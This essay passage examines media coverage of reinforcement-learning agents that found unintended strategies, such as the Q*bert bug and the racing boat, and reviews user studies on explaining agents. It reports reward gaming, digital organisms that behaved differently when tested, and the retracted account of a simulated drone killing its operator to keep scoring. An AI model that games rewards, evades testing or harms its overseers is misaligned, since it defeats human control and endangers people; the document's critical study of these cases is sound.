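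All six reports said that the agent came from an evolutionary method, so they were more accurate on this point than their headlines suggest. The BBC confused matters by contrasting this method with deep reinforcement learning, which it described as imitating biological neural networks. The Freiburg agent was also a neural network, with 1.7 million adjustable numbers and nearly the same structure as a well-known DeepMind agent. It differed in its training. In each round, the researchers tried 798 random variations of the network and combined the 50 that scored best.

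The claim that no human had found the bug doesn't come from the paper, in which Chrabaszcz and colleagues called the scores unprecedented but made no claim about what human players knew. Several reporters quoted Warren Davis, who designed the original arcade game and didn't recognise the behaviour. Davis hadn't worked on the Atari version, so his reaction is weak evidence about whether people who had been playing it since the 1980s knew of the bug.

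Some of those players discussed the video online. In mckafka99's forum thread *Qbert infinite points* (2018), one person who had played the Atari version heavily had never seen the bug. Another, FujiSkunk, recalled triggering it several times by moving the joystick while the game added up the end-of-level bonus, but always dying soon afterwards and never noticing any extra points. A player in LS650's thread *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (2018) remembered seeing it once on a real console. The two players who remembered the bug posted after the video appeared, which may have influenced their memories.

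The evidence that the bug exists outside the researchers' software is much clearer. Readers on several sites, including Slashdot (2018), suspected a fault in the program that imitated the Atari console. Within about a month, a player in mckafka99's thread had reproduced the bug on a real console. According to Atari Compendium, a fan reference site, a player has to pause very briefly after finishing the level, or an enemy appears and the game soon moves on. In 2020 a member of LS650's thread suggested that the bug occurs because an enemy that ends up below the bottom row keeps overwriting the timer that should end the level. The member called this "just theory" and had not yet tested it.

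The BBC's wording also covered the agent's other trick, luring an enemy off the platforms, and was almost certainly wrong about it. Atari Compendium credits a player named Tom E. Swingle with a nearly identical trick on the other side of the pyramid, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also treats the agent's trick as known. A careful reporter could have written that the game's original designer and many experienced players didn't recognise the blinking-platform bug.

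### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) reported his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?". In this account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The operator sometimes refused to approve a strike, so the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower the operator used.

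The story spread quickly. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces a tweet that summarised it in a few lines, from the Air Force training a drone to attacks on towers. The tweet's text did not mention that this was supposed to be a simulation, but an attached screenshot did. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) reports an Instagram video's claim that the drone "had a mind of its own".

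On 2 June the Society added a correction saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson as saying that the service had run no such simulation. Full Fact couldn't check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but after the source withdrew the claim, there was no evidence left that the event had happened. It also couldn't find out who came up with the thought experiment. News sites changed their stories too. PC Gamer corrected its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, but the article's web address still describes the killing.

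Hamilton maintained that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". A simple scoring rule can favour that outcome. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth a point each and the operator forbids four of the strikes. An obedient drone scores 6, and one that kills the operator and strikes every site scores 10. A penalty of 20 for killing the operator lowers that to −10, but a drone that destroys the tower instead still scores 10.

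The drone story only works if the drone can fire without permission. If every strike needs the operator's approval, as Robinson and Bridgewater's description implies, a drone that kills the operator can't attack anything and scores 0. Someone would also have to program the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy, and the drone would have to hit them during training before it could learn that this raised its score. Awarding points only for approved strikes would remove the incentive. The story is a reasonable illustration of a badly chosen reward, but it isn't evidence of how a trained agent behaves, whereas the racing boat is, because somebody ran it.

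### The wolf that ran into a rock

The wolf-and-sheep game that spread on the Chinese internet in 2021 was a real experiment. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a ChinAI newsletter that summarises and translates a Chinese article about it, says a wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second it took. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep, and one had learned to end its life by running into a rock.

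Many users of the social network Weibo saw themselves in the wolf. They compared the sheep to promotions and bonuses that young workers would never get, and the rock to *tangping*, or "lying flat", a term for refusing to compete and work overtime. They were mostly joking about their own lives, which isn't a misunderstanding of machine learning. But in the version of the story that spread, the wolf had concluded that the game wasn't worth playing, and the scoring doesn't support that.

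A wolf that runs straight into a rock loses slightly more than 1 point, while one that chases a sheep without catching it loses more than that after about ten seconds. If a chase lasts 20 seconds, the time penalty is 2 points. A wolf that catches a sheep 5% of the time then averages 10 × 0.05 − 2 = −1.5 points, so it does better by crashing. At a 10% success rate the two choices are about equal, and at 50% the wolf averages +3 points by hunting. Crashing was therefore the better choice only for a wolf that was still bad at hunting.

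Sdust, one of the game's designers, said in a later video that the main problem had been too little training. With more rounds, the wolves eventually learned to catch sheep, whereas more training would only have made the racing boat better at circling. ChinAI calls the wolf a "misspecified" system, and the time penalty probably did make learning harder, but the rules scored catching sheep far above crashing into the rock. The wolf is closer to the hunters who settled for hares because they couldn't yet cooperate well enough to catch a stag.

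Retellings often leave out a later success like this one, which makes a duller story. The same issue of ChinAI repeats Charles Ofria's account of simulated organisms that stopped copying themselves when they were being tested, which had already passed through a collection of anecdotes, a blog post and a Chinese discussion thread. ChinAI's version ends with the organisms getting past Ofria's second attempt to control them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes his third attempt, which worked.

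### Videos, books and interactive pages

A video can show that an agent did something at least once, and it shows a movement such as box surfing far more clearly than a written description. Viewers can't tell how often the agent succeeds unless the video includes its other attempts. For example, Chrabaszcz and colleagues posted a clip of the Q*bert agent on the blinking platforms, but the agent got a high score in only 27% of its 30 test games.

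Their paper covers eight games, and some of the results would make poor videos. In Seaquest, the agent dives to the bottom of the sea and shoots left and right until it runs out of oxygen. In Breakout, the best agent used the familiar tunnel strategy, but the same network quickly lost from other starting conditions. None of the six Q*bert reports in the table described these agents.

*Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, a forum post, found a similar gap in another laboratory's work. The laboratory's showreel contained several clips of agents using objects to climb to a higher floor, but a table in its paper listed a task of this kind as one where the agents earned no reward. The post's author later suggested that the table might contain a typo, or that the agents succeeded only sometimes. Either explanation is possible, and a success rate beside each clip would have shown which was correct.

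OpenAI's programmers gave the hide-and-seek agents large heads, bright eyes and wide smiles. According to Quanta Magazine, this made them easier to watch and suited the playful subject. In the simulator the agents are spheres, and their expressions are unrelated to their scores. OpenAI's post also reported the training settings in which agents never reached ramp defence and the disappointing results when agents tried new tasks, but news reports rarely mentioned either.

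Researchers sometimes cite films that hobbyists make of their own experiments. In Code Bullet's *AI Learns to Walk* (2019), a block figure that was meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues used it in DeepMind's 2020 post as their example of a simulator bug. The list *Specification Gaming Examples* explains that one leg overlapped the other, which produced "phantom forces" in the physics software. The list files the case under evolved creatures, but DeepMind's post, which is mostly about reinforcement learning, omits this detail. The post also links to a point about eight minutes into the film, so readers who follow the link miss whatever came before the slide. The film is good evidence that the bug exists, but neither the post nor the list gives the number of figures that trained without finding it.

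Popular books bring these stories to people who don't read research papers. The list *Specification Gaming Examples* credits Janelle Shane, who wrote *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019), as a source for at least four entries. All four describe evolved creatures, including the ones that fell over to gain speed, and also credit the collection *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. A reader who finds the same creature in a popular account, the list and the collection has therefore read about the same experiment three times.

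Interactive pages can include the failures that a short film leaves out. *Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) lets readers train a simple creature called a spark to stay near a light. The spark has four neurons, and three numbers determine its behaviour: the strength of the connections on the same side of its body, the strength of those that cross over, and its speed in the dark. Readers first adjust the numbers themselves, trying to raise the average score over 100 trials above 0.5. Then a program takes over. It changes the numbers slightly at random before each try, then moves them further in that direction if the score improves and the other way if it falls.

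The page shows the spark at several stages. After 50 tries it wanders, and after 250 it swims quickly but veers away from the light at the last moment. After 500 it charges at the light without stopping, and it doesn't follow the light well until 2,000. Another display traces hundreds of sparks from different starting points, some of which needed thousands of tries. Few news reports show so clearly how much failure comes before a polished result.

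Readers can also see that when the reward is changed to favour avoiding the light, some sparks learn to flee and others learn to stay still. Both strategies score well, so a designer who had pictured only fleeing would have to decide whether staying still counted as success.

The example is unusually tidy, though, because every spark eventually learns to follow the light, whereas real agents can get stuck permanently. The page also contains no loophole that would let a spark score well without doing the task. Bhatia and Banerjee acknowledge that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and a spark has four, but they still label the sparks' behaviours "love", "fight", "flee" and "freeze". These labels are easy to remember but could lead readers to imagine feelings in a system with three adjustable numbers.

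### "Cheat", "want" and "creative"

Researchers also use this kind of language in their own papers. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that their agent "stops showing interest in completing the level" and learns to "commit suicide". Baker and colleagues wrote that hiders "intentionally" change their environment. Yet Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient", and Igor Mordatch, another of the researchers, said it wasn't clear that the agents' knowledge was organised like a person's.

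Words like "cheat" are short, and readers understand them at once. Replacing every "cheated" with "raised its score in a way that its designers had not intended" would soon lose the audience. "Cheat" also makes it clear that a high score may not reflect skill at the task, which is the most important thing to know about the Q*bert record. The UK AI Security Institute also uses the word for language models, without assuming an intent to deceive.

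In ordinary use, cheating means breaking a rule that one knows about. Inverse put "Algorithms are cheaters" under its headline, and Alphr titled its report *AI learns to cheat at Q*bert*. Nobody had given the Q*bert agent a rule against making platforms blink, and it could not have read one. eTeknix objected that the AI "isn't cheating, it's exploiting the code", which is more accurate. The choice of word can also affect whom readers blame. MIT Technology Review wrote of "underhanded tricks" and concluded that people may need to limit which strategies AIs are allowed to use. Krakovna and colleagues trace the same kind of behaviour to errors in the task, which the designer can fix.

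"Cheat" fits a language model much better when the model receives written instructions not to cheat and does so anyway, because it can process the rule and still acts against it. A writer could reasonably use the word there and avoid it for the Q*bert agent, without deciding whether the language model understands the rule as a person would.

Saying that an agent "wants" something can help people predict what it will do. Someone told that the racing boat "wants" points would correctly expect it to ignore the finish line. CinemaBlend's *An AI Has Discovered A Never Before Found Q-Bert Glitch* suggested that the AI "seems to want to find ways to 'win'". But this reading also leads to wrong predictions. A player who wanted points and knew about the bug would presumably try to trigger it in every game, but the network failed in 22 out of 30. In CoinRun, until researchers moved the coin, people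 could easily have thought that the agent wanted it. The Cyber Hacker's copy of The Verge's story handles this well, explaining that the Q*bert agent was "not actively looking for exploits" and that small random changes had produced its behaviour.

"Creative" usually expresses approval. In DeepMind's post, Krakovna and colleagues attribute a desirable new solution to the agent's "creativity" and call an undesirable one "gaming", but argue that the same ability produces both. The important difference between AlphaGo and the block-flipping robot arm was in their rewards, though a reader could easily conclude from these words that they differed in character. If "creative" means only that a strategy was new and effective, as Hassabis suggested, it fairly describes move 37. A writer who means more, such as that the program recognised its move as original, needs evidence from the program's internal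 workings.

### A headline rewritten

A plain account of an unexpected strategy should give the scoring rule, what the agent did, why that scored and whom it surprised. Hinchliffe's headline, "AI breaks simulated laws of physics to win at hide and seek", could become:

In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, seekers earned a point for each moment they could see a hider. The simulator let an agent push itself forward while standing on a box and holding on to it. After about 380 million practice games, seekers had learned to ride boxes to the hiders' shelters, where they could see the hiders over the walls. The researchers who built the game had not expected this.

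This version is more than six times as long as the headline, which is too long for a news headline. A shorter one might be "Hide-and-seek programs learn to ride boxes, thanks to a quirk in their simulator". That is accurate, though it leaves out the score and the researchers' surprise.

In October 2026, Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) reported that AI agents had discovered, on their own, strategies that their creators hadn't foreseen. Researchers at MIT had left 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours, and six learned that they could throw a block further by releasing it in mid-jump. The researchers had not designed that to be useful. The agents ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, with a prompt that described them as naturally curious, and the article describes no scoring rule for those 30 hours. The headline would also fit a story about the hide-and-seek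 agents, but the island agents had not learned the throw by trial and error on a score.

Begeek did mention the prompt further down in its article, and it quoted a cognitive scientist who wanted more evidence about the thinking behind the behaviour. As in the Q*bert reports, the text was more careful than the headline. A few articles can't show how common this pattern is. Measuring that would take a content analysis, in which researchers sample coverage by a fixed rule and several people check each article for the same details, such as the number of failed runs.

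## Experiments on explaining agents to non-specialists

Some researchers test what people have understood about an agent, which journalists and film-makers rarely do with their audiences. They show people an agent, give some of them an explanation, and then ask everyone to describe the agent's strategy, predict its next move or work out what earns it a reward. People can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

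### Saliency maps and reward bars

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course. Participants watched a trained agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

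A control group saw only the game, the agent's actions and the score. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. The team made its maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, instead of blurring patches of the screen. The team told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", although Atrey and colleagues found that such maps can suggest explanations that fail when the game changes.

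Reward bars split the return that the agent expects by source:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and each term on the right counts only one type of reward. The study used six types, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. In the invented boat race with a 10-point bonus for finishing, circling would have a bar of 60 for targets and 0 for finishing, while racing straight to the finish would have a bar of 12 for targets and 10 for finishing. Comparing the bars could show people why the boat stays in the lagoon.

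At the end of the session, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, then added a little for finer points and subtracted a little for errors. Only the group that saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the control group.

Each group had about 30 people, so this is weak evidence that people need both. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than those who hadn't. The same comparison for saliency maps gave a smaller difference that could more easily be due to chance.

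The bars also helped eight participants notice that the agent's estimates included unwarranted penalties. During training the agent had sometimes attacked at random, including attacks on its own friends, and its estimates still included penalties for such accidents after the random attacks had stopped. None of the participants who hadn't seen the bars noticed this.

Participants who could describe the agent well could not necessarily predict what it would do. They guessed each attack before seeing its explanation, and no group improved over the session. When the agent made a seemingly counter-intuitive choice, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, no group did better than random guessing. At three other decision points, the people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. Some participants complained that they had too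 much information to weigh. People in the control group could apply a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy, which was sometimes right.

### Choosing which moments to show

A full recording of an agent is mostly dull, and a short clip may leave out what matters. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote a program that chooses the clips by calculating the importance of each situation:

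importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

For example, when Pac-Man is next to a ghost, one turn might have an expected return of 300 and another only 20, so the importance is 280. In an empty corridor, the two directions might have expected returns of 310 and 300, so the importance is 10. The program keeps the five most important moments it finds, along with the steps just before and after each.

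Forty people watched clips of two Ms. Pac-Man agents at a time and chose which one should play for them, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. The agents had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with highlights as with clips from random moments. For instance, if 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, 78% would with highlights. Clips from the start of the game were much worse. They misled people comparing the best agent with the weakest, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on.

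In this experiment, highlights had a clear advantage over random clips for only one pair of agents, but in a second experiment with 48 people, they had an advantage for all three pairs. Participants in the second experiment chose better with highlights than with random clips but were no more confident, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a summary has left out.

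Huber, Weitz and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, with 133 people and three Pac-Man agents that had different reward functions. One received the game's usual score, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Among people who saw no saliency maps, those shown highlights picked the higher-scoring agent in an average of 2.1 out of three comparisons. Those shown clips of typical play averaged 1.6, and guessing would average 1.5. Highlights also helped people identify which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy.

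Adding saliency maps to the clips made no significant difference, though there were signs that they helped people describe strategies in their own words. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. One participant wasn't sure whether to prefer an AI that looked around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. The doubt is reasonable, because a bright patch on a map doesn't show whether the agent is using the information well.

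Neither study asked people to predict an agent's next move, so the benefit of highlights is clearest for comparing agents and recognising their goals. Highlights have a weakness even for comparisons, because two agents of very different ability may act alike in the moments their summaries include, as *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out.

Highlights also don't show how often a moment occurs. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so they don't give a single event too much weight. The clip of the Q*bert agent would have needed such a label.

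### Working out what earns the reward

Someone who can predict that the boat will turn left again may not know that it turns because of the targets. A few studies test whether people understand why an agent acts as it does by training several agents on different rewards in the same game and asking people to tell the agents apart.

Septon, Huber and colleagues asked 127 people about agents driving on a simulated highway and 159 others about Pac-Man agents (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). One driving agent, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Participants had to say which of two rewards the agent prioritized, or whether it favored neither.

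Reward bars improved the answers in both games, while highlights alone helped only in Pac-Man. For the Fast and Furious agent, whose two main rewards were close in value, people got 55% of answers right with reward bars and highlights, and 44% with reward bars and ordinary moments. People who saw only videos got 26% right with highlights and 18% with ordinary clips. Guessing among the three answers would get a third right, so the videos alone may have misled people about this agent.

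The bars had an advantage because they label each source of reward and show its size, so people could read an agent's priorities directly from them. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. People's confidence and satisfaction hardly changed, even though their answers improved. In a follow-up study, *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) combined the bars with clips that contrast the agent's choice with an alternative, and people did better with both than with either alone.

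*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested explanations that used altered images of the game, changed so that the agent would have acted differently. The images significantly improved participants' understanding of the agents' strategies, but they did not help participants judge how much to trust each agent, and participants were not satisfied with them.

The hardest test is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw single moments from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals that agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

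| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers after reading it were little better than guesses. Those who felt confident or very confident were correct about 28% of the time. The reward forecast worked mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only that agent's forecasts included negative rewards.

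Of the agents in these studies, this one behaves most like the strange racing boat. Even with the video, only 45 of 100 answers identified its goal, while 49 said it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. After reading about the next action, people chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 answers, although half the agents had other goals. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is doing something sensible. If so, a viewer who sees a boat turning in a lagoon may assume it is trying to race and is lost.

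The study acknowledges most of its weaknesses. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, some found the instructions confusing, and there were no later checks that they were still paying attention. Nobody answered without an explanation, so the scores can be compared with guessing but not with what people would have worked out from the game alone.

Newer studies often measure something easier than whether people understand an agent's goal. *CausalXRL* (October 2026) asked participants whether they agreed that the explanations had helped them understand the agents. *ReShap* (November 2026) asked people to work out an agent's next action from a simplified version of its policy and to rate how much they trusted agents in game clips. Given the results above, neither a high rating nor a correct answer about the next action would show that people knew what the agent was trying to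 achieve. *BXRL* (2026) proposes explaining recurring patterns of behaviour instead of single actions, but says it is still an open question whether such explanations improve human understanding.

### Does human-like wording change people's minds?

Critics worry that words like "thinks" and "decides" lead readers to overestimate AI systems. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States. Most answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read about how these systems "think and make the decisions they do", and others read about "the mechanisms behind them", but the facts were otherwise the same.

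The questions included who was to blame when an AI system caused harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and whether AI would match doctors and teachers. The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compared how well the data fit the hypothesis that the wording matters with how well they fit the hypothesis that it doesn't. On 12 of 13 measures, the data favoured little or no effect of wording. The result for whether AI would match teachers was inconclusive.

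Results for language models alone were less clear. There was weak evidence that wording affected views on teachers, and five measures were inconclusive, including how much people blamed the AI itself and whether they feared losing control of it.

To check that reading could change opinions, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the participants articles about severe dangers from AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive, so a single session can shift some views. But the articles produced no clear change in whom people blamed or in their fear of losing control, so the check doesn't show that the study could have detected an effect of wording on those two questions.

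According to Hou and colleagues, two earlier experiments, from 2024 and 2025, also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording on people's judgements of AI products. Together these results make a large immediate effect of ordinary human-like wording unlikely, but they don't rule out a small effect or one that builds up over years of headlines.

Human-like design may matter more than human-like description. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. The smiling faces that OpenAI gave its hide-and-seek agents are more like those features than like a choice of verb, though viewers did not have to rely on the agents for anything.

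Trust also has several parts, including perceived benevolence and capability. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant with either one function or three. The three-function version seemed more versatile, but the number of functions had no other statistically reliable effect. People who saw the assistant as more human-like tended to consider it more benevolent, but not reliably more capable, once the researchers accounted for how intelligent it seemed. These ratings were collected at the same time and are only correlated, so they don't show that seeming human made the assistant seem benevolent.

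### From Pac-Man to the racing boat

Someone watching a clip online would probably do worse than the people in these experiments, who had more preparation and more reason to concentrate. Participants in the Pac-Man studies by Amir and Amir and by Huber and colleagues learned the rules, passed a quiz on them and earned a bonus for correct answers. Most of the studies recruited paid participants online from a few English-speaking countries, and some samples were small. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested its summaries of cooperating agents on 20 people whose average age was under 23.

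The experiments also tested people within minutes of the explanation, so they don't show how much people remember later. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans could connect them to years of chess experience, but someone who learns about a reward function from a news story has little reason to remember it. A month later, a reader who understood the explanation might recall only that a boat went in circles and caught fire.

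Some of the results still apply fairly directly to public accounts of unexpected strategies. People judged an agent's ability better from clips chosen by a sensible rule than from its first few moves, which is a good reason for film-makers to choose clips carefully and state how typical they are. Splitting the reward by source helped people see an agent's priorities, so an article about the boat should probably include the points for targets as well as the picture of the lagoon. People can feel sure about an agent while misjudging its goal, so an editor shouldn't rely on readers saying that a story was clear.

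Reward bars would be less useful for explaining AlphaGo's move 37, a shoulder hit. Self-play rewarded only the result of the game, so each move would have a single bar, for winning, and the bar would be highest for the move the program chose. A reader would learn that AlphaGo rated the shoulder hit highly but not why.

None of these experiments used an agent that had found a loophole its designers had missed. Even the agent that tried to lose a life was doing what its designers intended. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a closer case, in which 70 people had to identify what in an agent's surroundings had caused an unexpected or undesirable action. However, surroundings such as the lagoon only partly explain the boat's behavior, which also depended on the scoring rule.

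The wording experiments leave a similar gap. "Make decisions" is milder than "cheat" or "commit suicide", and readers who already use a chatbot may have firmer opinions about language models than about a program playing Q*bert. Researchers could show people the boat video alone, with the scoring rule, or with a caption calling the boat a cheat. They could then ask who was responsible for the circling, and what the boat would learn to do if it trained again with targets that never reappeared. Viewers who understood the score would expect circling to stop earning points, while those who thought the boat was lost or badly behaved would have no particular reason to expect a change.
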